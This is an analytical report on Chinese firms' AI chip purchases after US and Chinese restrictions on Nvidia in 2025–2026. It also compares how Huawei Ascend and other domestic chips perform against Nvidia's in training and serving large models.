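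Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that Nvidia's share in China was hard to count, but that Ascend had probably overtaken it on the figures Huawei could gather. Huawei has an interest in that conclusion. Its figures may also cover Nvidia's official sales but miss the older stock, cheaper cards and smuggled chips that IDC's total may include.

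## What Chinese cloud and AI firms bought and planned to buy

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu rarely disclose which chips they buy, and their executives say little in public about instructions from Beijing. They are more open about spending and shortages. In 2025 Tencent said it had spent less than planned because advanced chips were hard to get, while Alibaba blamed a worldwide shortage of components. These explanations deserve some scepticism, because Chinese executives can safely blame Washington or the world market but take a risk if they blame the Cyberspace Administration of China. The dates of the companies' decisions are more useful evidence. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu were all buying or designing domestic chips before Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025.

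### The rush for H20s

In early April 2025 The Information reported that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s since the start of the year. Demand for computing power had jumped after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January, and buyers feared that Washington would soon block sales of the chip.

Nvidia's accounts make the figure plausible. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April, could not deliver another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, which adds up to roughly $15 billion. The American restriction therefore stopped about $10 billion of H20 sales within a few months. The CAC told companies in September to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, but even 100,000 of those would have come to only $1.1 billion at $11,400 each, the reported price of a similar later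 card.

It is harder to say who prevented the H20 sales that Nvidia hoped for after Washington promised licences in July. In early September, Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies still wanted the chip despite Beijing's discouragement, but Nvidia sold almost none that autumn. Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors in November 2025 that large orders had never materialised, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Chinese regulators had probably discouraged companies that wanted the chip in September from ordering it by late October, although the delay in American licences gave them another reason to wait.

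### Capital spending

Alibaba and Tencent publish their capital spending every quarter. The figures include buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, but AI chips are expensive enough to change the total noticeably.

| Quarter | Alibaba, billion yuan | Tencent, billion yuan | Access to Nvidia chips in mainland China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March 2025 | 24.6 | 27.5 | H20 on sale without a licence |
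| April–June 2025 | 38.7 | 19.1 | Washington restricts the H20 |
| July–September 2025 | 31.5 | 13.0 | Washington promises H20 licences; Beijing discourages the chip |
| October–December 2025 | 29.0 | 19.6 | Chinese customs tightens checks |
| January–March 2026 | 26.9 | About 31 | Washington allows the H200; Beijing keeps most out |
| April–June 2026 | 67.7 | 51.8 | Beijing still keeps the H200 out |
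| July–September 2026 | 50.5 | 65.1 | Beijing admits small numbers of H200s |

Alibaba's figures for April 2025 to June 2026 come from KrASIA, a business news site. Tencent's figures for the first half of 2026 come from AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings* and cover only operating capital spending, which is slightly less than total capital spending.

Tencent's spending fell by more than half between the first and third quarters of 2025. More than half of that fall happened by June, before the reported guidance against the H20, so the American restriction is the better explanation. Alibaba's spending peaked in the quarter when the United States imposed the restriction. Companies often pay for chips some time after ordering them, so the peak may include payments for H20s ordered in the rush.

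Spending jumped in 2026 while Chinese companies could import hardly any advanced Nvidia chips. Some of the money must have gone on domestic chips, but not all of it. KrASIA reported that Alibaba attributed its increase to AI infrastructure, including more CPUs, higher component prices and the timing of purchases. Tencent also paid well in advance for computing. Its free cash flow from April to June was minus 13.8 billion yuan, but would have been 37.6 billion without these prepayments, which therefore came to about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion).

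### Alibaba

In February 2025, before the H20 restriction, Alibaba announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, stood by the plan at the end of August, about two weeks after the first reports that Beijing was discouraging the H20. According to Alibaba's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he expected quarterly spending to vary with supply and possible changes in AI chip policy, and had contingency plans with several partners. He did not say which government's policy he meant.

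In November, an executive told analysts that Alibaba could not add servers fast enough to meet customers' orders and might raise its 380 billion yuan spending plan if supply allowed, according to a transcript on the financial site Equibles. Wu blamed a worldwide shortage affecting chip factories, memory, storage and CPUs. The shortage cannot be the whole explanation, because the big American cloud companies also faced it and increased their spending in those months, while Alibaba's fell. Chinese companies had an additional problem, but Wu did not say how much of it came from Washington and how much from Beijing.

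On 29 August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Alibaba was also developing its own new, more versatile AI chip. An article on the Chinese business site TMTPost (zhangxinyue, 2025) discussed the news in the context of US export restrictions and Chinese regulatory pressure. The April restriction and the August guidance came too late to explain the decision to develop the chip, because designing and testing an advanced chip usually takes years, but they could explain how many Alibaba later chose to make.

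By February 2026 T-Head had shipped 470,000 chips, and external customers used more than 60% of them, according to Caixin Global (2026). Alibaba later announced that the total was over 560,000, with more than 400 external customers.

"External" chips may include some that Alibaba bought itself. Alibaba has reported more than 100,000 of T-Head's Zhenwu chips on its public cloud, where customers rent them by the hour. If those 100,000 count as external and the external share in February was exactly 60%, Alibaba would have bought about 288,000 of the 470,000 chips, with 188,000 for internal use and 100,000 for its cloud. The other 182,000 would have gone to buyers such as China Unicom.

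Alibaba's customers apparently wanted more of these chips than it could offer. It raised the rental price of the Zhenwu 810E by 5% to 34% from 18 April 2026, citing global demand for AI and rising costs (TrendForce, 2026). Alibaba would have had trouble charging more if it had installed the chips only to please regulators. But both governments were restricting Nvidia's supply, which limited customers' alternatives, so the price rise does not prove that they preferred Alibaba's chip to an H20 or H200.

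In November 2026 Wu said that Alibaba was training the next version of Qwen, its main AI model, on T-Head chips, according to a Chinese transcript of the earnings call. The Chinese technology outlet 定焦One called this a landmark, because Chinese developers had usually trained their models on foreign chips and used domestic ones for inference. In September 2025 The Information had reported that Alibaba had been training smaller models on its own chips since the beginning of that year, before the H20 restriction.

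### Tencent

Tencent gives the clearest public account of a shortfall in capital spending. In March 2025 it expected to spend a low-teens percentage of that year's revenue, which Fortune (2025) reported as a plan to raise AI spending sharply. It actually spent 79.2 billion yuan, only 3% more than in 2024, according to the results in Utusan's *AI Strengthened Existing Core Businesses* (2026).

In the same results, Tencent reported an operating profit of 280.7 billion yuan and a margin of 37%, which implies revenue of about 760 billion. Capital spending was a little over 10% of that. If Tencent had meant 12% or 13%, its planned spending was 91 to 99 billion yuan, and it fell short by 12 to 20 billion ($1.7 to $2.8 billion). Twelve billion yuan would have bought about 140,000 H20s at $12,000 each.

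Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in March 2026 that the company's spending had been below internal expectations because of constraints on acquiring advanced AI chips. Mo and Kim (2026), who reported his remarks for Reuters, attributed the shortfall to export restrictions. This explanation fits the first half of 2025 well. In May 2025, Lau had told investors that Tencent had a strong stockpile of chips and would make it last with more efficient software. The company could therefore wait to buy more, and its spending fell.

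Export restrictions are a weaker explanation for the second half of 2025. Tencent lowered its spending forecast in November, again citing chip availability. By then Nvidia had some licences to sell H20s, and Chinese customs officers were inspecting shipments of them, so the "constraints" could have been American or Chinese. Tencent did not spend the missing billions on domestic chips that year, which suggests that it could not get enough of them or did not think they were good enough for the work it planned.

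### ByteDance

ByteDance is privately owned and doesn't publish detailed accounts, so most public information about its chip purchases comes from anonymous sources, who describe it buying from many suppliers. In September 2024 Reuters reported that ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips that year but had received fewer than 30,000 by July. At the time, Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China without an American licence.

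In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) on AI chips in China that year. About 60% of the orders were to go to domestic suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon, and the rest to Nvidia. The company planned to spend another $6.8 billion abroad, mainly on training with Nvidia chips. ByteDance disputed the report.

If the account is roughly right, ByteDance, one of China's biggest buyers, had chosen mostly domestic chips for its Chinese data centres about three months before Washington restricted the H20. Neither that restriction nor the August 2025 guidance can have caused the choice, though fear of a restriction could have. Earlier guidance might have contributed, since Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20. But ByteDance had ordered chips from Huawei earlier that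 year, so it probably had commercial reasons as well, such as getting more chips than Nvidia alone could supply and protecting itself against a cut-off.

ByteDance nevertheless rushed to buy H20s in early 2025 and became Nvidia's largest Chinese customer of the year. This is consistent with an original budget mostly for domestic chips, because ByteDance could add Nvidia chips without cancelling any Huawei orders. It needed so much computing power that the two suppliers were hardly substitutes. Only two reported instructions, both from Beijing, forced it to choose: the CAC's order to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D and the ban on Nvidia chips in its new data centres.

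ByteDance has also started designing chips. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the company was in talks to have Samsung manufacture its AI inference chip and hoped to have at least 100,000 that year. ByteDance must have begun the design well before the orders of autumn 2025, since it was nearly ready for production in early 2026.

### Baidu

Baidu spends much less than the other three but turned to domestic chips early. In August 2023 it ordered 1,600 Ascend 910Bs from Huawei for 200 servers, according to a Reuters report that November. The United States blocked exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China two months later, so Baidu seems to have ordered in anticipation of the rule.

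In February 2025 Baidu announced that it had switched on a cluster of 10,000 P800 chips from its own Kunlunxin unit, and on 25 April it announced a cluster of 30,000. The second announcement came 16 days after the H20 restriction. That is too little time to plan, manufacture and connect so many chips, so Baidu must have committed to the cluster while it could still buy H20s freely.

Baidu's and Alibaba's decisions to design their own chips are harder to attribute to either the American or the Chinese government than purchases from Huawei are. Neither government's actions were necessary for those decisions, since the two firms avoid paying an outside supplier's margin, can adapt the chips to their own models, and can sell what they don't need. American restrictions made in-house chips more attractive by removing the main alternative, and Beijing's guidance added customers, such as the state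 telecom companies.

### Cambricon's sales

Chinese chipmakers' sales figures can help check what buyers say about their purchases. Cambricon's are the most useful because it publishes quarterly results and earns nearly all its revenue from AI chips. In January 2026 it estimated its 2025 revenue at 6 to 7 billion yuan ($0.9 to $1 billion), up from 1.17 billion yuan in 2024.

| Period | Cambricon's revenue, billion yuan |
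| --- | --- |
| January–September 2024 | 0.19 |
| October–December 2024 | 0.99 |
| January–March 2025 | 1.11 |
| April–June 2025 | 1.77 |
| July–September 2025 | 1.73 |
| October–December 2025, from the January estimate | 1.4–2.4 |

Cambricon's sales rose sharply in late 2024, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H20 chips. They rose again in the spring of 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, and levelled off in the summer, just as Beijing reportedly began telling companies to avoid it. On these figures alone, Beijing's August 2025 guidance had no visible effect on Cambricon's sales that year.

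The guidance could have filled Cambricon's order book for 2026 without raising its revenue in 2025, because customers order months before delivery and the company can only sell what its manufacturers produce. But the figures do show that the boom didn't begin with that guidance.

The boom also depended on very few buyers. One unnamed customer accounted for 79% of Cambricon's sales in 2024. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that ByteDance accounted for more than half of Cambricon's orders. If ByteDance provided half of Cambricon's 2025 revenue, it spent 3 to 3.5 billion yuan with the company, a small part of the 24 billion (60% of 40 billion) it had reportedly set aside for domestic chips. Huawei may have received most of the rest, or ByteDance may have been unable to spend it.

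### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies rented computing power in overseas data centres, which gave them access to Nvidia's newest chips without having to bring them through Chinese customs. Hutong Research estimates that roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power came from these rentals. Rent is usually an operating cost, so much of this spending does not appear in Alibaba's and Tencent's capital spending.

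Nvidia was the first to limit this business in November 2026. Five people told the Financial Times that Nvidia had required cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. The requirement applied only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff had passed it on orally, much as Chinese regulators do with window guidance. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

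If a cloud company measures its services in chips, it would need about 20,400 of them to rent 10,000 to Chinese customers, and would have to find other customers for the remaining 10,400. This would be easy for a large international provider but hard for a company that had built a data centre in Malaysia just for ByteDance.

The American rule that followed two weeks later was much stricter. Under Nvidia's reported requirement, a foreign data centre with 20,400 H200s could have rented 10,000 of them to Chinese companies. It can now provide them with only about 760 before its suppliers need a licence for more chips. Some sellers were stricter still, telling specialist AI cloud companies that they would not supply Nvidia chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

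The effects were quick. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia, an analyst told Kok and colleagues. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. The start-up Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next main model, and Moonshot AI warned that its major releases could take more than a year instead of six months, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, but George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, still expected the company to become stricter about compliance.

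Washington kept Nvidia's newest generation out of these companies' data centres in China, whereas for the H200 it was mainly Beijing.

### Three million workstation cards

Companies could also get around the shortage by buying a weaker chip. In October 2026 two people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, which Nvidia designed for powerful desktop computers. At about $11,400 each, they would cost over $35 billion. All Chinese customers together had ordered more than six million, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026) reported that the card complies with US export rules and that the three companies plan to use it mainly for inference.

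Most of those cards will not arrive soon. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, or 300,000 to 600,000 of the six million. Another said Nvidia could make at most three million in 2027 for all customers worldwide. Commercial deliveries were due to start in early 2027. In November, Bloomberg's sources expected only "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" to arrive over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*.

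The buyers may not have wanted three million cards either. A company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to order ten times what it needs, and Tencent's plans for 2027 suggest that this happened. Tencent intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips, enough for around 380,000 of these cards if it bought no other Nvidia chips. An equal share of the three companies' reported orders would be a million cards costing $11.4 billion. Tencent's actual share is unknown and its budget was a minimum, but the gap is large enough to treat the $35 billion as an upper limit on what the three companies meant to pay.

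Smaller orders are better documented. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026) reported that on 13 October Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, disclosed a contract for 20,000 RTX Pro 5500s. They would cost about $228 million at the same price. Tansun warned that short supply and foreign technology restrictions could delay the cards or reduce their number.

The orders are striking because the RTX Pro 5500 performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which Chinese companies had shown little interest in a year earlier. 권 wrote that they had thought the 6000D too expensive for its performance, and Stan reported that they were also hoping Washington would allow a better chip. Nvidia has since stopped making the 6000D, and its price in China has reportedly doubled.

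The CAC's instruction of September 2025 mattered little partly because of its timing. The same instruction in late 2026 would have blocked far more business. Companies were evidently willing to order a very similar card 13 months later, so they must have thought that the earlier instruction had lapsed, that it did not cover the new model or that officials would approve imports in time. Such approval cannot be assumed, since Beijing did not let in the H200 despite orders for two million of them.

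### The budgets for 2027

On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its planned spending on buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware. Two of the sources said most of the money would go to Chinese suppliers if Tencent lost access to Nvidia altogether.

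Half of Tencent's planned 30 billion yuan would be 15 billion, more than twice Cambricon's 2025 revenue. The amount could be larger, because the 30 billion was a minimum and covered only chips. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia chips and related hardware overseas. None of the three had decided how much to move, and all were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce its new rule.

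| Company | Where more of the money may go in 2027, according to Reuters' sources |
| --- | --- |
| Tencent | Enflame, which it backs; Huawei is expected to remain its largest domestic supplier |
| Alibaba | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | Its own chips, while it keeps buying from Huawei and Cambricon |

Each company is therefore favouring a supplier it owns or has invested in. This gives it some control over scarce chips, which ordering from Huawei would not. Wu told investors on 19 November that domestic computing power was developing faster than Alibaba had expected and that the domestic share would keep rising, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

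Domestic chips will probably not replace everything the companies lose. Three of Reuters' sources expected Chinese cloud providers' total AI investment to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. In May, Alibaba expected to invest far more than 380 billion yuan over five years, according to Yicai Global (2026). In November, it said it might lower its long-term target for computing capacity. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reported that Wu linked the change to new computing policies around the world. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said of the American rule on 18 November.

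Reuters' sources attributed the new budgets to that rule, not to any Chinese instruction. Beijing had been discouraging Nvidia purchases for more than a year, yet Tencent had still planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. However, much of the threatened computing power was abroad, where Beijing had tolerated and sometimes encouraged Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips. Beijing's restrictions also help explain why the money is moving to domestic suppliers. Without those restrictions, a company that lost its rented servers in Malaysia could have tried to buy some of the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong.

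## How domestic chips perform in training and inference

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving budgets to domestic chip suppliers, but the evidence on how well these chips perform is thinner for training than for inference. In Huawei's own tests, its Ascend chips ran a large model at about 90% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, chip for chip. The best-documented large models trained on domestic chips come from Huawei itself and state-owned China Telecom, while DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train one in 2025. Training and inference on Ascend both take a lot of engineering that companies buying Nvidia chips can mostly avoid.

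### Single chips

Huawei's main chip in 2025 and much of 2026 was the Ascend 910C. Efficiency figures in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) imply that it can do about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, slightly less than the commonly published speed. The figures for the newer 950PR come from Huawei's announcement in September 2025, when the company planned to start selling the chip in early 2026.

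| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | Memory, gigabytes | Memory speed, gigabytes per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | About 640 | 64 | 1,600–1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 1,500 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR, as announced | 1,000 | 128 | 1,600 |

The 910C does arithmetic five times as fast as the H20 and reads memory four-fifths as fast. Compared with the H200, it has about three-quarters of the arithmetic speed and two-thirds of the memory speed. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for reading users' prompts, which needs less memory speed than writing answers, and gave it a cheaper, slower type of memory. Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E has 96 gigabytes of memory, the same as the H20.

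The older 910B also has slow links between chips. Two 910Bs in one server exchange data at about 60 gigabytes per second, compared with up to 900 for H20s, according to the test set-ups in *MixServe* (2026). *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training image-and-text models on Ascend chips, also lists slow links among the 910B's shortcomings, and warns that the chip's 64 gigabytes of memory could interrupt the training of very large models.

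### Linking 384 chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 system links 384 Ascend chips and 192 general-purpose processors so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. In an ordinary cluster, the eight chips inside a server have fast links to each other but much slower ones to chips in other servers. In CloudMatrix384, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and the added delay is less than a millionth of a second, according to Zuo and colleagues.

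The system uses 448 switch chips to connect its 384 AI chips. Each of its 48 servers contains 7 switch chips. The other 112 are in 4 racks that hold only switches, and the whole system fills 16 racks.

Fast links between chips matter most for "mixture-of-experts" models, which include most of the large Chinese ones. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model uses 8 of them for each token. The experts do not fit on one chip, so in each of these layers the system has to send the token's data to the chips that hold its experts and collect the results.

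The extra hardware uses a lot of electricity. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, estimated in April 2025 that a whole CloudMatrix384 draws about 559 kilowatts, or 1,460 watts per AI chip including the switches and other parts. Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. On these figures, Huawei's system needs about 50% more electricity for the same amount of arithmetic and 70% more for the same memory speed. That is a problem for operators paying full price for electricity, though less so for those with a local discount.

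Other Chinese companies have copied the approach. Huanqiu's *上海人工智能实验室发布《超节点技术体系白皮书》* (2026) lists similar systems from Sugon, MetaX, Alibaba Cloud and H3C. According to the article, developers will have to repeat their work for each system if the software is incompatible.

### Serving DeepSeek-R1

Zuo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips, using separate groups to process prompts and generate answers because the two tasks make different demands on the hardware. Ninety-six chips processed prompts, which is mostly arithmetic because all the words in a prompt can be handled at once. The other 160 generated answers, which depends more on memory speed. Each 910C has two processors, so this second group had 320, enough for each processor to hold a single expert, with spare copies of the busiest experts.

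The researchers compared their results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and the slower-linked H800. SGLang is a free program for running models.

| System | Reading prompts, tokens per second per chip | Writing answers, tokens per second per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| Nvidia H800 in DeepSeek's own service | 4,026 | 1,850 |

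The 910C therefore reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both kinds of work. The paper's summary gives a higher figure for reading prompts, 6,688 tokens per second, but this is a projection that assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly across the experts. The summary also ranks Huawei's system above Nvidia's because it divides each result by the chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. That is a fair measure of how well the software uses the chip, but buyers care more about how many chips the job takes.

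These results don't compare the 910C with the chips Chinese companies could have bought instead, but a rough calculation is possible for one of them, the H20. DeepSeek-R1 requires at least 74 billion operations per token, two for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses. At peak speed, an H20 could therefore process at most 4,000 prompt tokens per second, well below the 5,655 that Huawei measured on the 910C. The H20 is more competitive at generating answers because its memory is faster, especially when users want quick replies. Huawei's system generated 1,943 tokens per second per chip when each user waited about 50 milliseconds for a token, but only 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds.

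The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) found that the H200 generated text about 10% faster when both ran at 700 watts. If the same held for DeepSeek-R1, a data centre would need about five 910Cs to replace four H200s. Allowing H200 imports would therefore have given Chinese companies a better chip, but Huawei's chips could have done the same inference work.

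The researchers also had to convert the model to 8-bit whole numbers, because the 910C lacks the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek used. The converted model still performed about as well as DeepSeek's own service on 16 standard tests, never scoring more than 0.8 points lower and on some scoring higher.

Huawei ran these tests with SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that rents out access to AI models. The Nvidia figures come from other people's tests under slightly different conditions. For example, each H100 was handling 128 requests and each Ascend 96. DeepSeek has since provided better evidence. On 1 December 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models on Ascend chips, and said its own operations had shown that the chips could deliver inference to the highest standards, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu,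 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. DeepSeek is a close partner of Huawei, but it has paying customers who would notice a slow or unreliable service.

### What developers have trained on domestic chips

Claims that a model "runs on" or "was trained on" Chinese chips can refer to different amounts of work. In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (2026) distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns basic patterns from an enormous body of data, from post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and takes less computing power. Shen wrote that, as of June 2026, domestic chips were widely used for inference, but none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them.

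In April 2025, the month Washington restricted the H20, *Pangu Ultra* (Pangu Team, 2025) described a 135-billion-parameter model that Huawei had pre-trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. The team reported a utilisation of over 50%, which is the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity that went into the model's calculations. Meta had reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model on Nvidia's H100s. A slower chip can still do less work at a higher utilisation, but Huawei's figure suggests that its cluster was not spending most of its time waiting.

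That model was "dense", so it used all its parameters for every token and did not have to send data to different experts. A month later, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025) described a Huawei mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. Utilisation started at 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. The engineers raised it to 30% on about 6,000 chips by making the chips calculate while data was in transit, storing temporary results elsewhere and moving busy experts between chips. The larger cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that rate, training on 13.2 trillion tokens would take about 105 days, compared with 166 at the original utilisation.

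In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips for the successor to R1. Technical problems persisted, and DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers in its office. It used Nvidia chips for training instead and kept working with Huawei on inference. The newspaper's anonymous sources said the failure was the main reason the model missed its planned release in May.

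The Pangu papers and the DeepSeek account are compatible. Huawei simulated thousands of designs to choose model shapes that suited its chips, and its engineers could change any part of the software. DeepSeek had built its methods around Nvidia, including training with the 8-bit number format that the 910C lacks. DeepSeek is the more useful case for judging the effect of Beijing's guidance, because most companies that received the guidance also had their own models and Nvidia code. DeepSeek reportedly tried to follow official encouragement but went back to Nvidia because the alternative did not work.

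By late 2026 more developers were trying again.

| Developer and model | When reported | Stage on domestic chips | Who made the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei-led team, DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters | June 2026 | Post-training only, on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Shenzhen government |
| China Telecom, Xing4.1-Preview | November 2026 | Pre-training, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Developer |
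| Alibaba, next version of Qwen | November 2026 | Training under way on T-Head chips | Alibaba's chief executive |
| DeepSeek, V5 | November 2026 | Training planned on Ascend chips | Anonymous industry sources |

James (2026) reported the June result in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The team adjusted all the model's parameters, which is harder than the common shortcut of training a small add-on. But the model had already learned most of what it knew, and Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported at the time that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. The V5 plan is even weaker evidence. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes it to a report in STAR Market Daily, and DeepSeek had tried and failed to do something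 similar the year before.

China Telecom has published the most detail. *TeleChat to Xing4*, by the company's Xingchen AGI Lab (2026), describes pre-training a mixture-of-experts model with 285 billion parameters, of which it uses 17 billion per token. The lab found that the 910C was strong at multiplying large grids of numbers but weaker at simpler calculations and at reading memory. It therefore gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, so that large multiplications made up more of the work. This made training about 10% faster.

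Some problems were worse with more chips. The servers' general-purpose processors, which assign work to the AI chips, sometimes did so late because they were busy with other tasks. Reserving processor time for training increased speed by 1–2% on 512 chips, but by 5–10% on 8,192, where one late chip can delay many others. A company that tests a few hundred Ascend chips may therefore underestimate the problems it will have with thousands.

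The lab also published large gains in inference speed, such as reading prompts 4.68 times as fast. The figures came from a Huawei simulator, which the lab warned might be optimistic. They compare two designs on the same chips, not Ascend with Nvidia.

The finished model appears to be good. It tied for third place in agent tasks on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, with 96.2 points against the leaders' 96.6, according to Zhidongxi's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026). Scores this close to the maximum hardly separate the best models. The model also came third in coding, ten points ahead of fourth place, so it could compete with at least some models from leading private developers.

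The 285-billion-parameter model is too small to show whether domestic chips can train the very largest models. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reported that the team had limited itself to fewer than 300 billion parameters in total and 20 billion per token so that the model would respond quickly. The DeepSeek model that the Huawei-led team post-trained is more than five times as large. China Telecom is now training trillion-parameter models on Ascend chips but has not yet reported results in the same detail.

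China Telecom is state-owned, so it also has less choice of chips than most buyers. Training a respectable model on Huawei chips is a success for it, even if the same work would have been cheaper on Nvidia's. A private company choosing chips to train its main product has to care more about the delay.

### Moving a model off CUDA

A company switching to Ascend first has to replace the model's operators, the small programs that each perform one kind of calculation. Huawei's CANN software includes ready-made versions of common operators, but programmers have to write the rest in Ascend C, which takes more manual work than CUDA. They must cut the data into pieces that fit the chip's small internal memory, schedule the transfers and specify when each step must wait, according to *AgenticCANN* (2026). The main difficulty is often getting the Ascend C code to compile at all, whereas with CUDA it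 is making the operator fast.

Gao, Pan and Su (2026) pointed out in *CANN Bench* that each new family of models brings new calculations, which engineers have to adapt to the chip again. In September 2026 Huawei released the code it had used to pre-train and post-train its openPangu-2.0 models (TechNode, *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code*, 2026). Other developers can copy from it, but mostly where their models resemble Huawei's.

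AI can now do some of the adaptation. *TrainBridge* (2026) used AI agents to move five training programs from Nvidia chips to the 910C, but ran the programs on only one to eight chips. AI models are trained on far less Ascend C than CUDA code, and almost none of the operators they write for Ascend are correct on the first attempt, according to *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026). Many compile and run but give slightly wrong numbers.

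The second problem is numerical errors, which can be worse than a crash because the model would still produce fluent text. An operator might, for example, round too early or mishandle the edge of a block of data. Engineers look for such errors by running the same input through the original and new versions and comparing the results layer by layer. The original usually runs on Nvidia chips, so a company without any would find this comparison harder.

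The best outside account of the whole process is *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026), by a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. It describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. One version scored other models' answers to questions about values and safety, and the other answered questions about images.

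Yu had to make twelve changes to the software that connects Ascend chips to vLLM, a popular program for running models. Some faults appeared only after the system had started normally and received its first real request. One silently corrupted the model's output as data passed from one group of chips to the next.

Communication between chips also caused trouble. Yu turned off two features that would have sped it up because they failed with the image model. The text model worked best with about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, dozens of requests were waiting and each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed.

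The last step is to prepare for failures. Under sustained load, memory errors on the chips sometimes stopped the service, and the messages were too obscure to trace to a cause. Yu set up a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary, which took several minutes.

Both models eventually gave correct results, but Yu concluded that the main cost of using the system was engineering, not hardware. The study covers one server, one version of the software and two unusually demanding models, so a simpler model might be much easier to run. Later versions of the software have probably fixed some of the faults. Still, Yu's results differ greatly from Huawei's own, and most data centres that follow Beijing's guidance are closer to Yu's position than to Huawei's.

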